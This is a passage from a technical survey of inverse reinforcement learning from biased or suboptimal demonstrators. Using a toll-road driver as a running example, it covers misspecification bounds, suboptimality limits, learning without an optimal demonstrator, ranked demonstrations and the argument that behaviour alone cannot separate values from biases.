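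Both examples start from a small error in the weights, but a small error in the assumed behaviour can do more harm, because the learner infers the weights from behaviour. Suppose a rough road and a paved road take equally long, but the rough road damages the driver's cargo, which is as bad for the driver as losing 10 minutes. With T = 1 minute, a Boltzmann-rational driver would take the rough road once in 22,000 trips. The actual driver is distracted on some trips and takes it on 1% of them, so the Boltzmann model is wrong about only one trip in a hundred. A learner that assumes this model infers that the damage is equivalent to losing ln 99, or about 4.6, minutes. When the rough road later saves 6 minutes, the learned reward favours it, although taking it leaves the driver the equivalent of 4 minutes worse off.

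Hong, Bhatia and Dragan showed in 2022 that small biases in a demonstrator's behaviour, if chosen adversarially, can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. They also identified conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of human behaviour, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound.

In two papers from 2023 and 2024, Skalse and Abate characterised which deviations the standard models of choice are robust to. They concluded that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. A wrong discount factor can cause such errors, because potential shaping depends on it. If the demonstrator uses γ = 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98, the learned reward may contain a shaping term that cancels only at 0.98. Under the true discount factor, this term leaves a bonus of 0.01 times the average of the shaping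 function η at the next state, and η can be large enough for the bonus to outweigh the rest of the reward. Whether this happens depends on which of the equivalent rewards the learner returns.

### Known limits on suboptimality

The learner can recover some of the lost information if it knows how suboptimal each demonstrator is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) considers one optimal demonstrator and several worse ones, as in a racing team with professional drivers, test drivers and trainees. For each worse demonstrator, the learner knows a bound ξ on how far the demonstrator's value falls below the optimum from any state. A feasible reward must make the first demonstrator optimal and keep the others within their bounds.

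In their two-state example, the optimal demonstrator takes action 1 in the first state and the other demonstrator takes action 2. The first demonstrator's optimality requires r₁ ≥ r₂, and the limit on the second demonstrator's suboptimality adds r₁ − r₂ ≤ ξ. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ξ = 0.1, this limit reduces the share of feasible reward pairs from 50% to 9.5%.

The general result builds on the formula for the feasible reward set, in which V is the optimal demonstrator's value and G is the value lost by one deviation. For each additional demonstrator, the discounted total of G along its behaviour must be at most ξ from every starting state. This restricts G only for actions that the additional demonstrator takes and the optimal one never does, so a demonstrator who behaves optimally adds no information.

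Rare actions add little information either. Suppose ξ = 0.5. If the worse demonstrator always takes a certain wrong action, then G is at most 0.5 for that action. If the demonstrator takes it with probability 1% and visits the state only once, the limit is 0.5/0.01 = 50, which doesn't restrict G because G can never exceed 10 when γ = 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1.

V is still unconstrained, so potential shaping is as much of a problem as before. The zero reward also remains feasible, because every demonstrator is optimal under it. A known minimum difference in return between two demonstrators would exclude it, but an upper limit on suboptimality cannot.

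Poiani and colleagues also show that the smaller set is at least as hard to estimate as the set for a single demonstrator. Estimating it can take many more queries if the worse demonstrators act randomly, because the learner has to estimate how often they take their rare actions. If no ξ exceeds the lowest probability with which a worse demonstrator takes any of its actions, an algorithm that samples every state and action equally often needs the fewest possible queries, up to logarithmic factors.

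### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

These results do not help with the toll driver unless the log also contains an unbiased driver. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. For each demonstrator, the method finds the set of all rewards under which that demonstrator loses no more than a known amount, then keeps the rewards that appear in every set.

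The toll example shows how two biased drivers can reveal the true reward. A second driver acts as if a dollar were worth only one minute, so takes the toll road whenever it saves more than 4 minutes. This driver loses 0.33 per trip on average. Suppose the learner knows that the first driver loses at most 1.33 and the second at most 0.33, but not whether each overvalues or undervalues a dollar. If a dollar is really worth w minutes, the first driver loses (16 − 4w)²/48, which is at most 1.33 for w between 2 and 6. The second loses (4w − 4)²/48, which is at most 0.33 for w between 0 and 2, so w must be 2.

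The result depends on how exact the limits are. If both are twice the true losses, w can lie between 1.17 and 2.41. If the first limit is too low, at 1.0, and the second is twice the true loss, w lies between 2.27 and 2.41. That range excludes the true value, and the learner could not detect the error from the data.

Kim and colleagues give two general guarantees. They require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all states and actions. Let f* be the share of discounted time that the truly optimal policy spends on each state and action, and f_k the same for demonstrator k, whose limit is ε_k. Under any reward that respects the limits, the optimal policy then falls short of the best policy by at most

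ε_k + ‖f_k − f*‖₁,

where the last term adds up the absolute differences. The first part holds because demonstrator k falls short by at most ε_k, and the second because no single reward exceeds 1. The bound also holds for mixtures of demonstrators, but it is useful only if some mixture comes close to optimal behaviour.

The second guarantee covers cases like the two drivers, where no demonstrator needs to be nearly optimal. For every reward that is wrong by more than a tolerance, there must be a correct reward and a demonstrator whose loss under that correct reward almost equals the demonstrator's limit. The optimal policy must also outperform that demonstrator by more under the wrong reward than under the correct one. The demonstrator's loss under the wrong reward then exceeds the limit, apart from the tolerance.

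A new demonstrator cannot enlarge the set of remaining rewards. It shrinks the set if its limit is below α/z, where z is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the new one spends elsewhere. If the reward is spread evenly over the z visited pairs, all earlier demonstrators earn the maximum of 1/z, but the new one earns (1 − α)/z. This shortfall of α/z exceeds the new demonstrator's limit, which rules out this reward. With 100 visited pairs and α = 0.2, the condition requires a limit below 0.002.

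Both guarantees concern how well the optimal policy scores under the learned reward. A constant reward is perfect by this measure but gives a planner no guidance. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the remaining reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy known to be much worse.

In a test on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the learned reward, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with twenty. With a maximum-entropy method, the shortfall shrank only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the pooled behaviour of demonstrators who are all far from optimal.

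In a second test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on demonstrators who each knew one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would get.

The limit is the hardest requirement to meet, because someone who doesn't know the true reward has to know how much of it each demonstrator loses. Lap times might provide this number for racing drivers. Where no such measure exists, Kim and colleagues treat the limits as settings to tune, and the guarantees then no longer apply.

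### Outperforming the demonstrator

*Outperformance Inverse Optimization* needs no numerical limit. It looks for weights whose best option matches or beats the demonstrated one on every feature. The training loss is the maximum of θ·φ over all options minus its maximum over the options that meet this standard.

Suppose a driver on a free route misses a turn and takes 33 minutes instead of 30. The toll road would have taken 18 minutes and cost $4. If a dollar counts as four minutes, the demonstrated trip scores −33, the free route without the mistake scores −30, and the toll road scores −34. The suboptimality loss is 3, even though these are the weights the driver acts on. The new loss is zero because the 30-minute free route has the highest score and is at least as good as the demonstrated trip in both time and money.

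This loss does not correct the driver's bias about tolls. When the driver takes the free road to avoid a toll, no other route is at least as good in both time and money. The second maximum then covers only the driver's own route, so the new loss equals the suboptimality loss. The method can correct wasted time or money, but it still learns the trade-off between them from the demonstrator.

Kitaoka's theorem bounds the probability that, in a new context, the best option is not unique or scores lower than the demonstrated option on some feature. The explicit bound on mismatch for an optimal demonstrator is a special case of this theorem.

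Kitaoka also proves that no bound covering all weights that fit the sample can shrink faster than d/n. In a constructed problem with d = 11, n = 500 and three options per context, there is at least a 5% chance that some weights that fit the sample have an error above 0.004. The upper bound for this problem has the same rate, but at δ = 0.05 its value is 0.51, more than 100 times as large.

In one experiment, Kitaoka took optimal solutions of 20 knapsack problems and lowered each item count by one with probability 0.2. With a subgradient method and 20 features, the new loss produced weights that outperformed all 20 damaged solutions in 98% of runs, compared with 16% for the suboptimality loss. With 100 features, the figures were 76% and 0%. The new loss did worse only with a Newton-type optimiser on the same problem, where its results were worse in 148 of 250 runs and better in 75.

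Two other experiments used real citation data, where the task was to choose a limited number of papers that cover the words in a set of linked papers. With the subgradient method, the new loss won 92 of 100 runs on one data set and 81 of 100 on the other. All these scores come from the training contexts, so they show that the optimiser can find suitable weights but don't test the generalisation bound.

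The aim can also be too easy to achieve. Suppose an agent may choose up to three of ten jobs, and each job is a feature. Equal weights make all sets of three jobs tie for best, and at least one of these sets contains every job the agent chose. So the loss is zero whatever the agent chose, and the weights contain no information about the agent. Kitaoka proves that equal weights always achieve zero loss for a broader class of problems.

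### Ranked demonstrations

A demonstrator's bias matters less if someone else judges the results, because the judge's preferences then constrain the reward function instead of the demonstrator's. Suppose a dispatcher without the driver's bias ranks recorded trips and prefers an 18-minute trip with a $4 toll to a free 30-minute trip. A dollar is then worth at most 3 minutes to the dispatcher, which rules out the driver's value of 4 minutes.

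In 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX, a method that trains neural-network rewards on ranked trajectories. The method maximises the likelihood of the ranking under the Boltzmann-rational model, treating each comparison as a choice between two trajectories. In Atari games and simulated robot tasks, policies trained on the learned rewards often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

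For linear rewards, a ranked pair is a demonstration with two options, so the bounds of order d/n apply if the pairs are independent and the person who ranks them never errs. These bounds limit how often the learned reward misranks new pairs from the same source. They do not cover trajectories better than any in the log, which a policy that beats every demonstrator produces.

Guaranteeing that a learned policy will outperform the demonstrator requires an assumption about how well the learned reward extrapolates. If every policy's value under the learned reward is within ε of its true value, the policy that is best under the learned reward outperforms any demonstrator whose true value is more than 2ε below the optimum. Brown, Goo and Niekum published a condition of this kind in 2020. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is worse, but rankings of the demonstrations alone cannot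 show that it holds.

Kim and colleagues point out that such results guarantee an improvement but do not recover the rewards that make the true optimum optimal. Rankings also require strict preferences, so two demonstrators who are equally good overall but know different portals provide no ranking, even though their combined knowledge would be useful. For one ranking-based estimator, Kim and colleagues construct data on which the error never falls below a fixed level, while their own first bound can be arbitrarily small.

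The 2020 paper also describes a way to rank without a judge. The learner trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, makes its actions increasingly random, and assumes that more randomness makes the result worse. This is true for the toll driver, who loses 1.33 per trip, compared with 3.33 for a driver who picks roads at random. But the driver is optimal under the biased reward, so that reward predicts the same ranking, and rankings produced this way cannot reveal the bias.

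### Can behaviour separate values from biases?

All these methods require some information or assumption beyond the recorded behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. They assume that the learner is given the person's exact policy, but not the reward or the planner, so more observations cannot help.

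Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. For the toll driver, they include:

| Planner | Value of a minute | Value of a dollar of toll |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best route | −1 | −4 |
| Doubles every toll, then picks the best route | −1 | −2 |
| Picks the worst route | +1 | +4 |
| Follows the driver's habits whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |

All four pairs predict the same choice on every trip in every city. The last planner works with any reward, so every reward is compatible with every policy.

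A learner that relies on behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out a large regret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that for any policy the learner might follow, some reward makes its regret at least half the largest possible. The largest possible regret occurs under some reward R, and it equals the difference between the highest and lowest values that any policy achieves under R. A policy's regrets under R and −R add up to this difference, so at least one of them must be half the largest possible regret or more.

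The usual response to such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and argue that this preference favours the wrong pairs. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that explains the behaviour yields the policy, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest such pair. A short program can then turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as the habitual planner with a reward of zero, or a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

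A realistic pair of planner and reward also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are biases, so it is probably more complex. Even if the learner found the realistic pair, reversing the signs of both planner and reward would give an almost equally simple pair with the opposite values.

The argument is only partly formal. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could give the true pair the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term with no accepted definition.

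Observing the driver in more environments doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the driver treats a dollar as worth four minutes at cash booths but two minutes with monthly billing. Cash may trigger a bias, or the driver may really dislike handling it. The driver might say, "I should have taken the toll road," but this remark is also behaviour. The learner has to assume that it reflects the driver's values better than the choice of road does. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no observation can establish them. They add that people often agree on when someone else is acting irrationally, so people must share some of these assumptions.

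One response is to restrict the planner. Evans and colleagues (2015) inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which a strong preference for immediate rewards makes preferences change over time. Other researchers learn the planner itself, either by assuming it is close to Boltzmann-rational or by training on cases where the reward is known. Both approaches rule out the degenerate pairs by assumption, so they are consistent with the theorem.

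Another response is to treat apparent biases as the best use of limited time and computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could in theory provide a prior over planners, but they consider it extremely difficult in practice and object that it would equate human goals with those of evolution.

Even a rough normative assumption can help a lot. Suppose the learner assumes only that the driver weighs minutes correctly and multiplies tolls by a factor between 1 and 3. Since the driver acts as if a dollar were worth four minutes, a dollar's true value to the driver lies between 1.33 and 4 minutes. A planner that uses the four-minute value can lose up to 2.37 minutes per trip on average, while one that uses 2.67 minutes loses at most 0.59.
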